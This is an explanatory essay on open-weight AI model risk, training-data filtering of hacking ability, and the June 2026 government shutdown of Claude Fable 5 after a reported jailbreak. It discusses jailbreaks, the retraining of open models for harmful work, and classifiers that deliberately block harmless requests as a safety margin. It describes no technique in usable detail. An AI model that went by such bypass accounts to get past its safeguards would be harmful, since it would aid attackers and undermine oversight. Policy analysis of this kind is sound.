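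Waiting to release a model keeps it from everyone who would have used it well, and prevents little harm if another company releases something similar the next month. So the argument for waiting depends a good deal on whether other developers would wait too. In 2026, several companies in China and the United States were competing to have the best open-weight model.

The two sides also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their software, including old systems that get little attention, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This is plausible, since hosted models often refuse such work. But defenders also have to get their fixes to users. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that the open-weight GLM 5.3 could turn security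 fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Until users receive an update, a model like that helps attackers more.

### How researchers estimate marginal risk

As with jailbreaks, the harm that counts is what a release adds to the harm people could already do with other tools. Researchers call this marginal risk, and to estimate it they have to compare what happens with the release to what would happen without it.

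Suppose that 100 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and ten succeed using search engines and existing models. If a new model raised the number of successes to 12, its marginal risk would be two successful attacks a year, multiplied by the damage each one does. If the model also led another 50 people to try, and they succeeded at the same rate, there would be 18 successful attacks, and the marginal risk would be eight attacks a year multiplied by the same damage. Marginal risk is difficult to estimate in practice, partly because nobody knows how many people would try.

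Researchers can measure the success rate more easily than the number of attempts. They can give two groups of volunteers the same task and let only one group use the model. More cheaply, they can compare the model's test scores with those of models already available. For open-weight models, a careful tester also has to retrain the model for harmful work first, because an attacker could do the same.

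In July 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that also advises on Section 1201, published the US government's main report on open weights. It assessed the risks and benefits that open weights add beyond those of hosted models and other technologies. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting the models then available or to rule out restricting later ones. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. That was sensible for the models of 2024, but it is of little use for judging models that can write exploits for about $1,000.

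In August 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested the worst case by retraining the larger one to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The retrained model was weaker than o3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time, and perhaps slightly better at biology than other companies' open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that the release would not advance the frontier of dangerous abilities by much.

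By 2026 the comparison had become less reassuring. In the two governments' tests, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models at writing exploits, but it did better than the Chinese GLM-5.2 and set a new high for open-weight models. Critics can argue that the release raised the level of hacking help anyone can get without safeguards, and supporters can reply that better help already existed. Anthropic made a similar comparison in June 2026, when it tested Kimi K2.7 and other models against Fable 5. But the best hosted models have safeguards that take time and skill to get around, so they are a fair baseline only for attackers who could jailbreak them.

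Using other open-weight models as the baseline can also hide a gradual increase in danger. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but after ten releases the total increase may be large. A government that cares about the total would have to choose a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024.

### Removing what a model knows

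A developer can't control an open-weight model after release, but it can decide beforehand what the model learns. If it leaves dangerous material out of the training data, the model has no knowledge of that material for a user to unlock.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and released it as open weights by 4 November. The company had noticed that the model was getting steadily better at hacking as training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both from the version it released, but kept the ordinary coding tasks. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

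Moonshot then tested two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro on exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks and a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But training had raised the unfiltered version's score about 57 points above that of Kimi K3, an unfiltered model from three months earlier, and filtering removed only a sixth of that gain. Someone who wants help with hacking is still much better off with the filtered K3.1 Pro than with K3.

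Filtering may matter more for marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that of models people can already download. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The released K3.1 Pro scored below that, while the unfiltered version would have scored about five points above it. On this one test, Moonshot kept its promise not to go beyond what open models could already do, but only because DeepSeek's model had already scored fairly high.

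Filtering training data is less useful if someone can easily teach the model the material that was removed. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues and the best-known research on this, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material about dangerous biology. The models kept their other abilities and withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the missing kind of text, far more than it took to undo safeguards added after training.

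This is encouraging, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for example in a document. Later models may be better at this, and many can now search the web. The filtered models were also hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model may be able to infer more of the missing information.

Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology. A model trained without text about a particular virus lacks certain facts, but a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs already has most of what it needs to exploit them. That would help explain why the model lost so little from Moonshot's cuts. The company's comparison doesn't show how much of the lost ability a determined user could restore by training the released model on security tasks.

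Filtering training data gives developers back some influence over models they can't recall, because users can remove a refusal much more easily than they can supply knowledge the model never had. Filtering also affects honest users. A security engineer who downloads K3.1 Pro gets a slightly worse assistant, and she can't apply to Moonshot for the missing knowledge the way she could apply to Anthropic for fewer restrictions.

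### The price of running a leading model

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few people own a computer that can run it at a useful speed, because its 1.4 terabytes have to fit into fast memory. Nvidia's H100, a chip commonly used for AI work, has 80 gigabytes, so the model would fill 18 of them, and processing questions would take additional memory. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost $450,000. K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's further-trained version of the same model, presumably needs about as much memory.

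Renting is easier but still expensive. If we also assume that each chip costs $3 an hour, 18 of them would cost about $39,000 a month. Amazon (2026) found that K3.1 Pro cost an average of $1.58 per task on its software engineering test. At that price, renting chips would be cheaper than paying per task only above about 25,000 such tasks a month. A large firm might run that many, but a security engineer working alone would not.

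Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. But Amazon designed Ergo to run on Amazon's own chips, and TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), thought it unclear how easily others could run it on different ones. Gupta (2026), in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, observes that businesses accept paying more to host it themselves so they can keep their data in house.

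Hobbyists have found cheaper ways to run large models. Willison (2026) described people who ran Kimi K2.5, an earlier model with a trillion parameters, on a laptop by reading parts of it from the disk as needed. One of them got about 1.7 tokens a second. At that speed, an answer of several hundred words takes around ten minutes, and a long programming task could take weeks. When a model refuses a question, most people would rather rephrase it than run another model this slowly.

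A smaller model is a more realistic choice. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that could run on a single server scored 10 points below the top model on a general index of ability, and the best that could run on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below it. Users can therefore get lasting control cheaply with a much weaker model, or keep most of the top model's ability if they can pay for a server.

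### How far open-weight models are behind

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days each open-weight model was behind hosted models by finding when a publicly available hosted model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. Both were behind models from Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5.2 was then in the lead.

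Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may be preparing their models for the public tests, so the longer gap is probably closer to what users experience with unfamiliar work.

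The gap also depends on the task. In results Amazon published with Ergo, K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a public programming test, compared with 75.2% for Fable 5.2. On Amazon's own set of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5% and K3.1 Pro 13.1%, while Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%. Amazon had an incentive to choose tests that favored Ergo, which makes Ergo's poor score on the long tasks more convincing. Users lose little by choosing an open-weight model when they need a single answer, but they lose a lot when they want an agent to work unattended for a day.

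Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says these models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best hosted models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. If that continues, a safeguard on a hosted model will keep an ability from the public for some months rather than permanently. Software companies can still use those months to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model able to exploit them.

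Pliny's case against safeguards depends partly on how far the top companies are ahead of open-weight models. A lead of three to ten months lets them delay the spread of dangerous abilities, but there is no sign yet that they can stop it.

### Chinese models and American chips

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on it had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Mozilla cautions that this ranking covers only traffic through OpenRouter, which attracts developers more than ordinary chatbot users.

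People who adopt these models to avoid depending on a few American companies therefore depend on a few Chinese ones for the next version. Moonshot can't withdraw the models they already have, so in that respect they are safer than subscribers. But the Chinese companies decided how to train the models and what to leave out, and they could stop publishing weights at any time, either by choice or because the Chinese government made them. In October, China proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware and finding software flaws. If officials applied these controls to model weights, Chinese developers might have to publish weaker models or none.

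The US government can't recall the weights either, so it has tried to limit the computing power available for the next models. Existing rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use them remotely in data centres elsewhere. A new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also added licence requirements for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, said it was meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

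The rule doesn't forbid anyone to download or use a Chinese model, so its effect on users will be indirect and slow. If Chinese developers get less computing power, their next models may come later or be further behind, and people who rely on open weights will have to use older models for longer. American releases such as Ergo could fill part of the gap, but a company that publishes weights to win customers may stop when it no longer needs to.

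Mozilla notes that Washington debated going as far as a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against one. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) mentions reports of possible new restrictions on Chinese AI companies. A ban would mainly stop law-abiding businesses from using the models and would do much less about copies already on private machines, including those of criminals.

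### Users, hosting firms and other developers

Ordinary users have gained the least control so far. Most people who want a chatbot open an app, and Business Standard (2026) reported that closed models still dominate everyday chatbot use. Open-weight models are more popular for programming and for agents, where a single job can use a lot of text and price matters more. Even organisations have trouble with them. In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 51% of organisations that adopted open models got them into regular use, compared with 63% for closed ones. When asked about obstacles, 27% of the developers mentioned infrastructure costs, and only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

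Many people use open-weight models through a hosting firm, which runs the model on its own computers and charges for access. The firm can log requests, add filters and close accounts, just as Anthropic can, so its customers give up much of the control they would have over a downloaded copy. But customers who dislike one firm's rules can look for another that offers the same model, whereas only Anthropic and its partners can offer Claude.

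Developers have kept some control over companies that host their models. Under Ergo's licence, The Rundown AI reported, a company that offers the model as a service needs Amazon's agreement if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. Kimi K3's licence has a similar condition. Small hosts need only follow the licence, but the large ones that most businesses would trust have to negotiate. Amazon can also profit from hosting Ergo on its own cloud service, one of the world's biggest.

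Other AI developers may have gained the most from open-weight models. The programming company Cursor used one of Moonshot's Kimi models to help build its own coding agent, and Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used one to produce early training data, according to Fortune (2026). Companies like these can retrain a model, choose new safeguards and sell the result without asking Moonshot about each change. Cursor's customers then have to follow Cursor's rules instead of Moonshot's, so power has moved from one developer to another, and users may not notice.

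Mozilla estimates that open models handle about a third of AI use but receive only 4% of the revenue. Some of the difference is probably money saved by users, who pay less for the same work. Lower prices benefit users but don't give them a say in what a model may do.

Open weights could give users indirect influence over developers' rules. A company that refuses too many harmless requests risks losing customers to an open-weight model, which it can't switch off, so it might relax its rules to keep them. The threat of leaving is more credible than the threat of jailbreaking, because a jailbreaker is still a paying customer. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned open-weight competitors when explaining why it had loosened its rules. Businesses that can afford a server are the customers most likely to leave, so they would also have the most influence over which rules change.

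## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak in June 2026

Claude Fable 5 ran only on computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled, so it could be withdrawn from everyone, unlike Kimi K3, whose downloaded copies nobody can recall. On the evening of 12 June 2026, three days after its launch, all its users lost access. The US government had heard that researchers could get past the model's safeguards, and had used export law to restrict it. The withdrawal is the most direct test so far of whether jailbreaking strengthens governments more than users.

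### From launch to shutdown

Officials already distrusted Anthropic. In April the company had announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown software flaws and exploit them without human help, and had at first given it to only 12 US companies. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*, the government approved a list of 111 more organisations, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 others, including one that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being labelled a "supply chain risk" after a dispute about limits on military use of its models.

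On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of approved partners. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

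A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times carried its account in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

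Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Peter Swire, a legal scholar interviewed by Scientific American, thinks this complete shutdown was the government's real goal. He is probably right, since an official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model.

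### Two accounts of the same finding

Officials described the controls as a last resort. One told Politico that they came "after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official blamed the company's "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

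Anthropic gave a very different account that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the jailbreak narrow. The company said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It added that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no leading developer could release a new one.

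The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had, and no public evidence settles the question. Officials describe hours of talks early on Friday, while people close to the company describe a sudden demand with no details of the threat.

The evidence on the technical question is better. Anthropic found in later tests that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but independent experts had said much the same in June.

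One of them was Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic had sent her the Amazon report for an opinion, and she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work and had not bypassed its guardrails. She wrote that nobody could remove the model's ability to do this work without making it worse at defence.

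This was a jailbreak by the definition used here, because Fable 5 had first refused and Anthropic had intended it to refuse. Moussouris is in effect objecting to the rule that the researchers got around. Anthropic partly agrees with her, since it called the behaviour a borderline case that its safeguards block only out of caution. But the word "jailbreak" covers both a harmless answer and serious help with an attack, and the finding may well have sounded more alarming when described to a cabinet secretary by phone than it did in writing.

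Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. More than 40 people had signed it by the Sunday evening (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026), and nearly 150 had signed two days later (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories wrote that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good" (CyberScoop, *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). They also argued that the shutdown hurt defenders more than attackers.

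The letter deserves some weight because so many experienced people signed it, but Moussouris says that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report when they signed. Its two arguments are also in tension. If other models are nearly as good as Fable 5, neither attackers nor defenders lost much when it was withdrawn. The signatories could reply that defenders need every advantage, and that attackers are less likely to be affected because they don't obey export controls.

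Officials also had some reason to be cautious. Anthropic had said for two months that its Mythos models were too dangerous for general release, and had predicted that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak. Officials who heard of a narrow jailbreak within days of the launch might reasonably have feared that a worse one would follow, and a short pause to examine the report would have been defensible. But withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to limit access to the abilities described in the report, because anyone who wanted them could immediately use GPT-5.5 instead.

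### Using export law on a hosted model

Export controls usually restrict what companies may send abroad. The "deemed export" rule also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately by writing to a company. It had done this to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

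Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the legal basis plausible but uncertain. A model's weights fit the law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when somebody uses the model. Some of the model's answers, such as help with attack software, might count as controlled technology. But using a program on an American server has not traditionally counted as an export, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

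Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. A company that has had to withdraw its best product can hardly wait a year for a court ruling, so the government could get what it wanted even if the order might not have survived a legal challenge. The head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau also told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

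### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. On 26 June they let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the officials. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, which suggests that officials cared about who was using a model as well as how well it resisted jailbreaks.

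By then Anthropic had its new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic therefore gave honest users less useful help in some cases in order to block a technique it considered harmless.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A jailbreaker who gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches material that was safe anyway, and needs a stronger technique to get further. In Anthropic's view, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June had gone no further than this margin.

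If that is right, the margin worked as intended in June, but officials still treated the breach as a failure. A wide margin also gives people more rules to break. GPT-5.5 did the same work without a bypass, so nobody could have embarrassed OpenAI by getting it to do so. A developer could conclude that it should block less, so that there is less to jailbreak, or block even more to satisfy officials.

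Moussouris expected the second. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that every US model was now under pressure to adopt oversensitive guardrails, and that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. Her prediction has held up only partly. Anthropic tightened Fable 5 in July but evidently loosened its rules later, since Fable 5.2 blocked far fewer requests than the previous version in early tests.

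Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different attack tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little human effort it takes to turn the result into an attack.
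- Discoverability is how easily somebody else could get hold of the technique.

The first two describe what an attacker gains, and the other two how soon the jailbreak could become a problem outside the laboratory. The Amazon finding would score very low on capability gain, since weaker models could do the same. It would probably also score low on ease of weaponisation, because Moussouris says the researchers had to do several steps by hand. A technique that let beginners attack many kinds of system on the first try, and was already circulating online, would score high on all four. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that criminals are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

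A shared scale would have been useful on 11 June, when Jassy and Bessent had no common way to say how bad the finding was. But the draft scale is voluntary and doesn't bind the government, and the companies that would use it have an interest in low scores for their own models. An outside body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Fable 5's safeguards for the government, could score jailbreaks more credibly. The scale also leaves out the burden a fix puts on honest users, although that was the main lasting effect of this jailbreak on them.

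Finally, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and send them its threat reports before publication. It will also provide computing power for the government's tests and set up teams to work on the government's priorities. Anthropic presents some of this as a continuation of nearly two years of joint work. It is impossible to know how much of the rest it would have offered if its models had still been online.

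### What users, companies and the government gained or lost

Users lost the model for 19 days. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the jailbreak. Anthropic's other models kept working, so for many people the loss was probably only an inconvenience. After Fable 5 came back, programmers and security staff had more of their harmless requests flagged. Ordinary users gained nothing from the technique, because the researchers had found it during testing and Anthropic blocked it before users regained access to the model.

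Foreign users also learned that a decision in Washington could cut them off from an American model. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it is never a good idea to have only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that Chinese open-weight models would be an attractive back-up for some purposes, but that no other country is close enough to the United States in chips and data centres to worry the administration. The episode strengthens the case for open weights, but it doesn't give foreign customers much bargaining power yet.

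Anthropic lost its newest product while preparing to sell shares to the public, soon after a funding round valued it at $965 billion. It also benefited in some ways, since it is helping to write the severity scale and can cite the government's testers when it says its safeguards are strong. But it now has to keep the government's confidence as well as its customers'.

Anthropic's rivals seemed to benefit at first, because customers had to use something else, but the advantage didn't last. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The company could not launch the model broadly until July. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Amazon's position is the strangest, since it has invested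 at least $13 billion in Anthropic and its report led to the shutdown. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy had expected that result.

The government made the largest lasting gain, new influence over Anthropic with no end date. The jailbreak stopped working within three weeks. Lutnick withdrew the controls after what he called an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But he kept the right to reimpose them if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

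That influence has limits. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. Rozenshtein adds that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. Both points help explain why officials wanted a deal. They still got a good one, and the shutdown may have been more useful to them as a threat than as a permanent ban.

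### Licensing without a licensing law

President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary programme for sharing advanced models with the government. The order ruled out using the programme to create mandatory licensing, under which a company needs the government's permission before it can release a product. Ten days later Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

Critics with different politics concluded that the government was licensing models in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme had become an involuntary system of advance approval, citing both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made the same argument from the left. It accepts that no single step amounts to licensing. But the government had forced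 one company's models offline, then asked another to limit its launch, and in July it reportedly gave the second company permission to go ahead. A company in that position would find it hard to treat a request as voluntary.

"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of how the administration treated the strongest hosted models in the summer of 2026. An official told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. However, no rule obliges a developer to ask first, and the one formal licence requirement lasted 18 days. This did not apply to less capable models or downloaded copies.

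This licensing is unusually hard for outsiders to check. The administration reportedly finished its framework for advanced models in early August but did not publish it. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished in October and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called federal policy "increasingly draconian and opaque" in The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*. By contrast, users who dislike Anthropic's rules can at least read the company's explanation of its safety margin.

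There is a good case for the government having some power over AI models, although its secrecy is a reason to object to how it used that power. People harmed by an attacker using a jailbroken model did not agree to the developer's safeguards or to the jailbreak. A company deciding whether to keep selling a model must also consider its revenue. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that private companies should not decide which risks society bears, even though it considers the action against Fable 5 arbitrary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written days earlier that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also accepts that restrictions may sometimes be justified, but wants clear rules and consistent standards.

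The Atlantic Council, a think tank, has proposed such rules. The government would publish its criteria, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would review models. To suspend a model that the public already uses, officials would have to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

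The time limit would not have affected Fable 5, which was back after 19 days. The written finding would have mattered far more, because officials would have had to explain how an ability shared by several public models was causing broad harm. Under such rules, the government would still make the final decision, but customers and developers could see its reasons and contest them. People might also be more willing to report jailbreaks, since a company that found one could better predict what officials would do with the information.

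### Whether the jailbreak was the real cause

The government's new power may have depended less on jailbreaking than the sequence of events suggests. In the spring, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a more serious kind than the one Amazon reported, but GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Officials told Axios that they did not regard other models as national security threats because none exceeded the bar Mythos had set. Their decision about Fable 5 therefore depended on how capable they believed it was, as well as on the reported jailbreak.

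Officials don't need a jailbreak to restrict a model if they can do so before release just by asking. Lutnick's letter also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had most of what a jailbreaker would want. The National Security Agency wanted controls before anyone reported a bypass. When OpenAI explained the limited launch of GPT-5.6, it cited a government request and did not mention a jailbreak.

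Politics is another possible cause. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Warner cited the administration's open hostility to the company and questioned whether security was the real motive. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, complained in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* that the same bureau was letting companies sell advanced chips to China in return for a share of the money. This doesn't prove that officials were insincere about the risk, and the Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, concedes that another government might have done the same.

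This case involved a very capable model, a reported bypass and a hostile administration, all in one week, so it can't show how much each contributed. It does establish that a government can remove a hosted model from hundreds of millions of people within hours, and that a minor jailbreak can be enough to trigger this, but not how often it will happen. A similar jailbreak of an equally powerful model from a company on good terms with the White House would be more informative. If officials left that model alone, politics would look like the better explanation for what happened to Anthropic.

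### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

The threat of another shutdown seems to have changed at least one jailbreaker's behavior. In July 2026 Pliny, who usually publishes techniques to show what models can do, claimed to have a universal jailbreak but decided not to release it, for fear of causing more model bans. Outsiders can't check an unpublished technique, so the claim may be exaggerated. Pliny's reason for withholding it is believable, though, because a ban would take the model away from the people Pliny claims to serve.

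One argument for jailbreaking is that the threat of bypass deters companies from making stricter rules. In this case, the possibility of a government ban instead kept a jailbreaker quiet. That may have protected people if the technique was as powerful as Pliny said. But if other jailbreakers also stay quiet and don't tell the developer, the developer will have one less chance to fix the weakness before a criminal finds it.

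Pliny's decision also implies that a skilled jailbreaker now has a power that hardly existed before June. Someone who publishes a serious bypass of a leading model might get the model withdrawn, and so might a rival company that privately reports one to officials. This influence over developers depends on the government choosing to act, and ordinary users would lose the model too.
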